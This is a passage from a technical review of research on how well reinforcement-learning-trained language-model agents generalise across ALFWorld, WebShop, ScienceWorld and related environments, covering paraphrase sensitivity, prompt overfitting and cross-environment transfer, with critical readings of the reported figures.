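Chen and Chen show how much of ALFWorld a script can solve by using such regularities. Their script, Patrol, contains no language model. It counts how often each kind of object appears in each kind of place in the training tasks, then searches a new room starting with the places where the object was most common. To find a bowl, for example, it checks the cabinets one by one, opening them if necessary. Once it has the object, it follows a fixed plan for the task category.

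Patrol completes all 134 unseen tasks, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 seen tasks, in 11.4 steps. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld completes only 90.3 per cent of the unseen tasks. Patrol's success shows that the unseen rooms don't require a new kind of behaviour. An agent can complete the tasks if it has learned the usual places and six plans, and can recognise the object.

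Even recognising the object requires little attention to the room, because the trained agents also receive a list of permitted actions. "Take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on that list only when the bowl is there. When Chen and Chen blanked out every observation but left the list intact, the GiGPO agent with 7 billion parameters still completed 74.6 per cent of the unseen tasks. The agent doesn't depend on the list alone. It completed 83.6 per cent when they kept the observations and added false "take" actions to the list, and 23.9 per cent when they combined blank observations with false actions.

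The script shows that an agent can succeed in a new room without understanding it. Trained agents may not work the same way, but their success in new rooms is weaker evidence of understanding than is usually assumed. Chen and Chen acknowledge that Patrol depends on objects being placed similarly across ALFWorld's rooms. The same search order would work less well in homes with less regular layouts.

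ScienceWorld has fewer such shortcuts, because a familiar routine may not work on a new substance. This is some reason to expect larger gaps there than on ALFWorld, but it doesn't explain why two groups found such different gaps.

### What a small gap leaves open

The gap between an agent's scores on seen and unseen tasks is hard to interpret without the scores themselves, because an agent that does badly on both will have a small gap. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model that Chen and Chen tested completes 4.3 per cent of seen tasks and 3.0 per cent of unseen ones, a gap of only 1.3 points.

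Comparing each score with that of the untrained model avoids this problem. If S is the success rate on seen tasks and U the rate on unseen ones,

share of the gain carried over = (U_trained − U_untrained) / (S_trained − S_untrained)

In the RLVMR paper's results on ALFWorld, agents kept 71 per cent of their training gain on unseen variants after supervised training, and 93 per cent after either GiGPO or RLVMR. This percentage roughly corrects for an unseen set that is easier or harder than the seen one. It is unreliable when training has barely improved results on the seen tasks, because that gain is the denominator and is then close to zero.

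Tests on new variants also miss weaknesses that none of the variants expose. In ALFWorld, every permitted action succeeds, so an agent never has to check whether its actions worked. Chen and Chen made 30 per cent of the agent's manipulations fail, leaving the room unchanged. The GiGPO agent immediately repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still completed 87.3 per cent of the tasks, because it usually discovered the problem when its next action was unavailable. However, it needed 7.4 more steps per task.

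The agent also relied too heavily on its instructions. When Chen and Chen added the object's true location to the task, success in unseen rooms rose from 91.8 to 99.3 per cent. When they added a false location, the agent went there first in every task, and success fell to 64.9 per cent. A person given a false location would lose a few steps and then search elsewhere. These situations never occurred in the agent's training, so the tests don't show whether a little training on them would remove the weakness.

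### The same task in different words

ALFWorld generates its instructions from the same templates in the seen and unseen sets, so an agent can do well in new rooms while depending on particular words. Training can't discourage this, because if the instruction always calls an object by the label it has in the room, an agent that matches labels earns as much reward as one that understands the request.

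In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) described a failure they called prompt overfitting, in which an agent's expected reward is significantly higher with the prompt format used in training than with another format that contains the same information. They wrote four formats. Two list the goal, observation, possible actions and inventory on separate lines, in different orders. The third marks these parts with tags, and the fourth puts everything in ordinary prose.

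One study used PPO to train small models in two text environments, grid navigation and household tasks, with five seeds. After training on a single format, Flan-T5 models with 78 and 780 million parameters completed more than 90 per cent of the household tasks in that format, up from at most 45 per cent before training. Success dropped notably in the other formats.

Aissi and colleagues added a training objective that makes the model's internal representations of the same situation more similar across formats, and those of different situations less similar. This significantly improved performance in unfamiliar formats. They also conclude that ordinary training changes the model only superficially and doesn't teach it about its environment. The drop in success in unfamiliar formats is weak evidence for that, since an agent can learn something about its environment and still fail to act on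 it.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, tested this distinction on ALFWorld. They reworded each of 226 instructions from the seen set in 29 ways without changing the task. For example, "Put a book in sidetable" might become "could you put a book in the sidetable?" or "put a novel in the end table".

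| Training method | 7B, original | 7B, reworded | 1.5B, original | 1.5B, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| PPO | 86.0% | 49.8% | 56.5% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 75.8% | 50.9% | 73.4% | 46.7% |
| GiGPO | 95.8% | 61.8% | 84.4% | 53.8% |
| StraTA | 92.1% | 62.5% | 91.6% | 53.2% |

(StraTA, another reinforcement-learning method, has the agent form a strategy.) Rewording the instructions lowers the trained agents' scores by 25 to 38 points, far more than a new room does. It also removes differences between methods. At 7 billion parameters, PPO leads GRPO by 10.2 points with the original instructions but trails it by 1.1 with the reworded ones. Kim and colleagues call this a reversal of the ranking, but 1.1 points is too little to show that GRPO is better, so the safer conclusion is that PPO's lead disappears.

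They also describe the gains from reinforcement learning as largely eroded, which is true of the advantage over bigger untrained models. GiGPO's lead over the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, for example, shrinks from 13.7 points to 1.7. But the 7-billion-parameter GiGPO agent still gains 46.5 points over its own starting model on reworded instructions, 65 per cent of its gain on the originals.

Most of the drop in performance comes from synonyms for objects. Polite requests and extra adjectives make little difference, but when a synonym replaces an object's name, such as "novel" for "book", the trained 7-billion-parameter agents typically complete fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks. Ten of the 29 kinds of rewording replace an object's name, and the average depends heavily on that proportion. The drop would be smaller for users who mostly keep to the environment's own labels.

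After training, the 7-billion-parameter models could still match a synonym to the right label from ALFWorld's full list nearly 80 per cent of the time, about as often as before. But Kim and colleagues found that, at steps where the target was in view, trained agents took it over 90 per cent of the time under its original name and only 20 to 56 per cent of the time under a synonym.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to the labels the agent hasn't yet seen. An agent that is looking for a "novel" and finds a "book" doesn't know whether the next drawer contains something labelled "novel". Giving it the full list of labels removes that doubt. Without changing the agent, they built a small program that estimates how likely a better match is to turn up, and replaces the synonym with the closest observed label once a better match seems unlikely.

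This raised success rates on instructions with synonyms by 17.5 to 49.1 points, which is good evidence that linking the word to the object was the main obstacle. The GiGPO agent's average over all rewordings rose from 61.8 to 77.4 per cent but was still 18 points below its score on the original instructions.

Some trained agents are less sensitive. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trains an agent to do computer tasks without using more access than they require. The agent's safe success rate was 97.63 per cent with the full prompt, and cutting the prompt to one line lowered it by only 0.24 points. The same cut lowered the untrained model's rate by 3.70 points. But the experiment shortened the general instructions and didn't rename the files or tools in the tasks, which is the kind of change that hurt the ALFWorld agents most.

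The obvious remedy is to train on varied wording, and researchers have begun to automate this. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) trains models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason about images and text. During training, an adversary shifts the internal representation of the instruction, and the model has to keep its answers consistent. This reduced the performance drop on unfamiliar templates while largely preserving accuracy. The method was tested on reasoning benchmarks, where the model answers a question, so it is unclear whether it would help an agent that has to decide if a book it finds is the novel it was sent to find.

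## Where the gains stop: new categories, interfaces and environments

Agents trained in ALFWorld keep much of their gain on a new task category. In a new environment, the average gain is at most a few points, and many agents do worse than they did before training.

### Two categories left out of training

Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on four of ALFWorld's six categories and tested it on all six. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with LaMer, their own method. The success rates, in per cent, are:

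| Agent | Place one | Lamp | Clean | Heat | Cool (unseen) | Place two (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91.9 | 52.9 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 42.8 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary RL | 95.5 | 83.0 | 67.9 | 86.6 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| LaMer | 97.7 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 81.0 | 50.2 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model averages 83.3 per cent on the four training categories and 47.1 per cent on the two unseen ones. Most of that 36-point gap existed before training, when it was 27.5 points. Training added 23.8 points on the training categories and 15.1 on the unseen ones, so 63 per cent of the gain carried over.

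The heating and cooling tasks allow a closer comparison because they differ only in the appliance and one command, and the untrained model does about equally well on both. Ordinary training raised the heating score by 41.8 points and the cooling score by only 15.3. If the agent had only become better at searching rooms and carrying objects, both scores should have risen by similar amounts, so much of what it learned seems specific to heating.

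LaMer scores 22.9 points higher than ordinary training on cooling and 14.2 higher on placing two objects. It gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting state. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, and its next prompt contains the earlier attempts and reflections. Each attempt also earns credit for later successes:

Gₙ = gₙ + Σ γ^(m−n) × gₘ, with the sum over the later attempts m

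Here gₙ is the reward from attempt n itself, and γ is 0.6. A success earns a reward of 10. If the agent fails once and then succeeds, the failed attempt has a return of 0.6 × 10 = 6 (ignoring any discount within an attempt), instead of the 0 it would get in ordinary training. Training can therefore reward the agent for searching the wrong cabinets if the search helps on the next attempt. It also rewards the reflection for the result of the attempt that follows it.

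Both methods learn from 24 attempts per task, but LaMer takes about twice as long because it can't run successive attempts in parallel.

LaMer's advantage may depend on having more than one attempt. In WebShop, it succeeds on the first attempt 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent for the best ordinary method. Within three attempts, LaMer reaches 89.1 per cent and the ordinary method 75.2 per cent. The ALFWorld table doesn't show how many attempts its scores allow. If they allow three, LaMer's lead there could come largely from recovering after a failure, which would help a user only where failed attempts are harmless.

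The scores on the two unseen categories are also imprecise, each with a standard error of 9 to 12 points if the test used only ALFWorld's unseen rooms. The drop on unfamiliar tasks varies between agents, and RLVMR's agent lost only 8 points on its hardest split.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues tested transfer between tasks and between environments. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, they used SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items from the game Minecraft; and BabyAI, a grid world with simple navigation tasks. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

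Their first experiment stayed within one environment at a time. They sorted tasks into easy and hard according to how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them in eight tries, then trained agents on one half and tested them on both. The larger model's scores on the hard test tasks were:

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
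| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |

On WebShop, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60.1 points, or 94 per cent of the gain from training on hard tasks. The share is about the same on ALFWorld and BabyAI, but falls to 76 per cent on TextCraft and 64 per cent on SearchQA. An agent that has learned how a shop's search and product pages work can use that knowledge on harder orders. Finding a difficult answer with a search engine probably requires skills that an agent doesn't learn from easy questions.

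Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, which they say is the best order in most cases. Their overall scores give weak support for a general rule, since this order was best in 5 of 10 combinations of model and environment, and never by more than 2.4 points.

### From one environment to another

In the second experiment, each agent trained in one environment and took tests in all five. The table compares the change in the training environment with the average change in the other four, in points:

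| Training environment | 3B, same | 3B, others | 7B, same | 7B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | omitted | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

(The missing ALFWorld gain rests on an overall score that is lower than the same agent's scores on both easy and hard tasks, which is impossible. The overall 7B scores for TextCraft and BabyAI are also about 4 and 2 points higher than their parts imply, too little to change the pattern.)

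In environments where the agent hadn't trained, scores rose by an average of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. Of these 40 scores, 28 went up and 12 went down. BabyAI scores rose most, with average gains of 4.4 and 10.6 points. ALFWorld and SearchQA scores did not rise on average for either model.

Training on BabyAI caused the largest fall, cutting the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, but it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 15.3 to 28.4.

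Luck in training could account for some of this difference. Xi and colleagues test each trained agent eight times per task, but don't mention repeating any training with another seed. In other runs in the paper, 7-billion-parameter agents that had trained on SearchQA, TextCraft or ALFWorld went on to train in BabyAI, and their WebShop scores fell by 2.7, 15.3 and 8.6 points respectively. WebShop scores therefore fell in four separate runs of the larger model, so the damage is probably real, although its size is uncertain. An agent that had trained on WebShop before BabyAI barely changed, with its WebShop score going from 86.5 to 86.4.

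### Action lists, feedback and background knowledge

Xi and colleagues propose that the BabyAI agent did worse on WebShop because it had come to depend on a list of available actions, which BabyAI shows at each step and WebShop doesn't. This is plausible, since ALFWorld agents also did worse when Chen and Chen added false actions to their list. But the 3-billion-parameter agent trained with the same list and improved on WebShop. Xi and colleagues inferred the dependence from reading individual attempts and didn't test it with an experiment. Hiding the list during BabyAI training would test whether it caused the fall on WebShop.

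They also suggest that skills transfer more easily to environments that need little background knowledge, such as TextCraft and BabyAI, and less easily to those with strict rules for valid actions and sparse feedback, such as ALFWorld and SearchQA. Their own classification of the environments doesn't fully support this. It covers five properties: dense rewards, strict checking of actions, action lists, world knowledge and structured observations. TextCraft and ALFWorld have the same entry for all five, yet training in other environments raised TextCraft scores by 4 to 6 points on average and slightly lowered ALFWorld scores.

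Something outside the classification must matter, possibly the feedback the environment gives after a mistake. This version of ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, which gives the agent no hint about how to correct it. The ALFWorld prompts used by Feng and colleagues largely remove that problem by listing the permitted actions, so an agent might transfer well to one version but badly to the other.

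The best-supported explanation is that training improves how the agent searches. Training on SearchQA raised WebShop scores by 7.7 points for the smaller model and 18.5 for the larger. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search bar and chose the wrong kind of item, while the trained agent searched for the key details and found the right product. Training on WebShop added only about 2 points on SearchQA.

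### When training damages other skills

Liu and colleagues found mostly losses. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban or ScienceWorld, and tested it in the others. They repeated every training with three seeds and averaged the last four checkpoints of each run. For the starting model that had first learned from demonstrations, the success rates in per cent are:

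| Training environment | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0 | | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | | 13.0 |
| ScienceWorld | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell, by 4.4 points on average. With the other starting model, which had only brief training in WebShop, four of six scores fell. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are the most similar pair, since both involve finding objects in rooms and heating or moving them, but ALFWorld training cut the ScienceWorld score almost in half. *State2State* (2026) likewise found limited transfer from ScienceWorld's standard tasks to ALFWorld. Transfer improved when an agent instead practised on target states collected by exploring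 the environment.

Xi and colleagues found an average gain and Liu and colleagues an average loss, perhaps because Liu and colleagues had already prepared their models in several of the test environments. An untrained model can gain in any environment just by learning to give short, valid actions. The prepared models had less of this left to learn and more performance to lose. The two groups also used different model families, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

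### Which training environments do least harm

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that predict how well an agent keeps its other skills. They measured the richness of an environment's states by their average length in characters. They measured planning complexity by the average number of steps the starting model took, counting each failure as 50 steps.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Average steps | Rank for preserving other skills |
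|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two environments with both long states and long attempts do best. But four environments are too few to separate the effect of these two properties from that of the other differences between them, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative. The step count is also a rough measure of planning. The starting model failed more than 60 per cent of the tasks in every environment, so its average step count mostly reflects how often it failed. ALFWorld ranks last and ScienceWorld first, but they differ by only 1.5 steps.

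Another possible explanation is that agents that gain more in their training environment lose more in others. Training in ALFWorld produced the largest gain and the largest loss elsewhere, and training in ScienceWorld produced the smallest of each. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained longer in Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points and exceeded ALFWorld's. The average loss in the other environments grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points lost after ALFWorld training. Longer training in ScienceWorld increased the average loss from 2.2 to 4.0 points. Both the choice of environment and the amount of training therefore seem to matter.

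### Irrelevant text, reasoning and demonstrations

If long, cluttered states help, adding clutter should help too. Liu and colleagues inserted irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, into the observations of about half the training episodes. This raised 11 of 15 scores in other environments, and the average over all 15 rose by 2.8 points. Gains in the training environment barely changed.

The method reduced the average loss from 6.8 points to 4.0, but only one of the 15 scores ended above the starting model's. Liu and colleagues consider this result causal proof that richer states improve generalisation. Adding text did help, but the agent might have benefited from practice at ignoring distractions rather than from the amount of information. One of their suggested additions, a monitor in the room that displays a WebShop page, would also weaken the test, because the agent would have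 read WebShop pages before being tested on WebShop.

Having the model reason in writing before each action made a larger difference. Without this step, 13 of 17 scores in other environments were lower, and the average change across all 17 was a drop of 6.1 points. After ALFWorld training, the WebShop score was 1.0 per cent without written reasoning and 30.5 per cent with it. (Liu and colleagues describe some of the declines as more than 200 per cent, but a success rate can't fall by more than 100 per cent.) In ALFWorld, one agent did slightly better without written reasoning (77.0 per cent against 73.0), so testing only in the training environment would not have shown the declines elsewhere.

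The models were trained and tested with reasoning switched off, so the low scores may mean that training without reasoning damages other skills, or just that these models need to reason in an unfamiliar environment. Testing the starting model without reasoning would help distinguish between these explanations.

Demonstrations before reinforcement learning protected performance in the environments they covered, which included WebShop but not Sokoban. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent for the model without demonstrations, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 for the model with them. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score barely changed for the model without demonstrations, going from 12.5 to 12.8, but fell from 14.1 to 9.0 for the model with them. Demonstrations can therefore help when an agent's working environment is known in advance, but they offer no protection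 in one that nobody anticipated.

### No valid plans in two unseen domains

The most severe failure was in a model that writes a whole plan at once instead of acting step by step. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten planning domains, each with its own objects, actions and rules. A program counted a plan as valid if it could be carried out and reached the goal. After supervised training, 82.9 per cent of the model's plans for new problems in those domains were valid, but none of its plans were valid for 500 problems from two other domains.

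Reinforcement learning didn't change this. A version trained with GRPO, using the program's verdict as the reward, produced valid plans for 78.1 per cent of problems in the ten familiar domains, but still produced none in the two unfamiliar ones. With no successes in 500 attempts, the true success rate on those two domains is probably below 1 per cent.

The plans mostly used correct syntax and respected the conditions for each action, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned how to write permitted actions but not how to choose them for an unfamiliar purpose. It also depended on meaningful names. In a separate experiment, Belcamino and colleagues replaced these with arbitrary symbols in both training and testing, and success in a maintenance domain fell from 98 per cent to zero.

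One wrong step makes a whole plan invalid, so a score of zero doesn't show how much the model learned about planning. Without a score for the untrained model, we also can't tell whether training erased an ability or failed to add one. Belcamino and colleagues did each training run only once, and they caution that two unseen domains and one small model aren't enough to draw conclusions about other ways of training.

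### New rules and new action words

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from smaller changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a model with 11 billion parameters. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the new rule in both tasks.

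| Test under the new rule (text version) | Shared starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, success rate | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, accuracy per step | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

The navigation result is impressive because environments differ partly in the actions they permit. On a route with ten independent decisions, raising the accuracy of each from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent would raise the chance of a perfect route from 12 to 42 per cent. Supervised training made the model nearly useless under the new rule, as we would expect if it kept answering with compass directions.

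But the streets, landmarks and goal stayed the same, so the model only had to translate what it knew into different words. Chu and colleagues therefore show that a trained model can adapt to a new interface when the prompt explains it, but not that it can handle a new environment. The card game's gain of 3.5 points is small even for a changed rule. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore performance under new rules when it started from a model with too much supervised training.

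Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training may also come partly from the data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning uses eight sampled answers to each question, while supervised training usually uses one correct answer. With the same number of samples, supervised training generalised about as well on reasoning tasks. If the same holds for agents, the advantage comes from training on many different attempts, which reinforcement learning produces by default.

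### Training in several environments

A more direct way to broaden an agent is to train it in more environments. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in two of five environments in succession, in all 20 possible orders. The second round of training usually did little harm to what the agent had learned in the first. In the 16 orders that didn't begin with ALFWorld, the agent's score in the first environment fell by an average of 1.7 points. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. In a few longer sequences, agents trained in all five environments one after another did about as well as an agent trained on a random mixture of them.

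These results show that one agent can hold several skills. The five-environment experiments don't test transfer to anything new, because the agent trains in every environment used in the test.

The agents trained in two environments do allow a test of transfer, since each has three environments it never trained in. Their scores there averaged 3.8 points above the untrained model, compared with 3.4 points for agents trained in one environment, so the second environment added almost nothing on average. The choice and order of training environments mattered far more. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the three unseen scores by an average of 15.1 points, while ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by 4.9. Each order was run only once, so some of that range is bound to be luck.

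Larger collections of environments give somewhat better results. Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, generated simulated services, such as flight booking and restaurant reservation, along with tasks that require information from one service to act in another. They trained Qwen3 models on 800 demonstrations and then used GRPO on 2,154 tasks, moving from two services to three or more and finally to tasks where the agent has to question a user. On outside benchmarks, the model with 8 billion parameters improved as follows:

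| Benchmark | What it tests | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPlanning | Shopping under constraints | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| VitaBench | Coordinating several services | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Claw-Eval | General assistant tasks | 14.4 | 23.6 |

Gains of 7 to 9 points are more than twice the average that Xi and colleagues found, though the agent still fails most of the tasks. The benchmarks also resemble the training more than ALFWorld resembles WebShop, because they too involve calling software tools for errands and office work. Training in simulated environments doesn't guarantee improvement. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Arctic-AWM-8B, which another group trained on 3,315 synthetic examples, scores no higher than the untrained Qwen3 model on any of these three benchmarks.

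*Connect the Dots* (2026) trained another model of the same size on sequences of related tasks to teach it to use experience from earlier tasks in later ones. The model's scores rose in some domains it had never trained in, but the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

### A model with 122 billion parameters

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 11 billion parameters or fewer. Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments, reports results for a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion. It trained the model on its own collection of office tasks, which typically take 25 to 40 or more turns and involve spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and files. The success rates on a first attempt rose by:

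| Test | Gain |
|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from Surge's own collection | 17.3 points |
| Toolathlon | 9.6 points |
| τ²-Bench | 5.3 points |
| BFCL-V4 | 3.5 points |

All three outside benchmarks improved, which is encouraging because a smaller model might lack the capacity to learn general habits. Surge AI says the trained model began to make several independent tool calls at once and more often produced the requested file instead of stopping after its analysis. Both habits would be useful in many environments.

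The gains shrink outside Surge AI's own tasks, much as SPICE's lead in MLToolBench shrank from 20.8 points to 5.0 on new data sources and targets. The largest outside gain is on Toolathlon, whose name also appears in the title of the training collection. The company says the benchmark and the collection share no tasks, but they probably have a similar format, which would make Toolathlon an easier test of transfer than the other two outside benchmarks.

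The gains also come from the combination of supervised training and the reinforcement learning that followed. The company added the supervised stage because the untrained model earned a reward on only 16.8 per cent of the training tasks within four attempts. It then gave partial credit for each requirement met, which raised that share to 82.7 per cent. Its report mentions no repeated training runs, so the 3.5-point gain may come from a single run and would need repeating before anyone relied on it. A repeat by an independent group would be preferable, because the company sells such environments and has an interest in showing that their benefits transfer.
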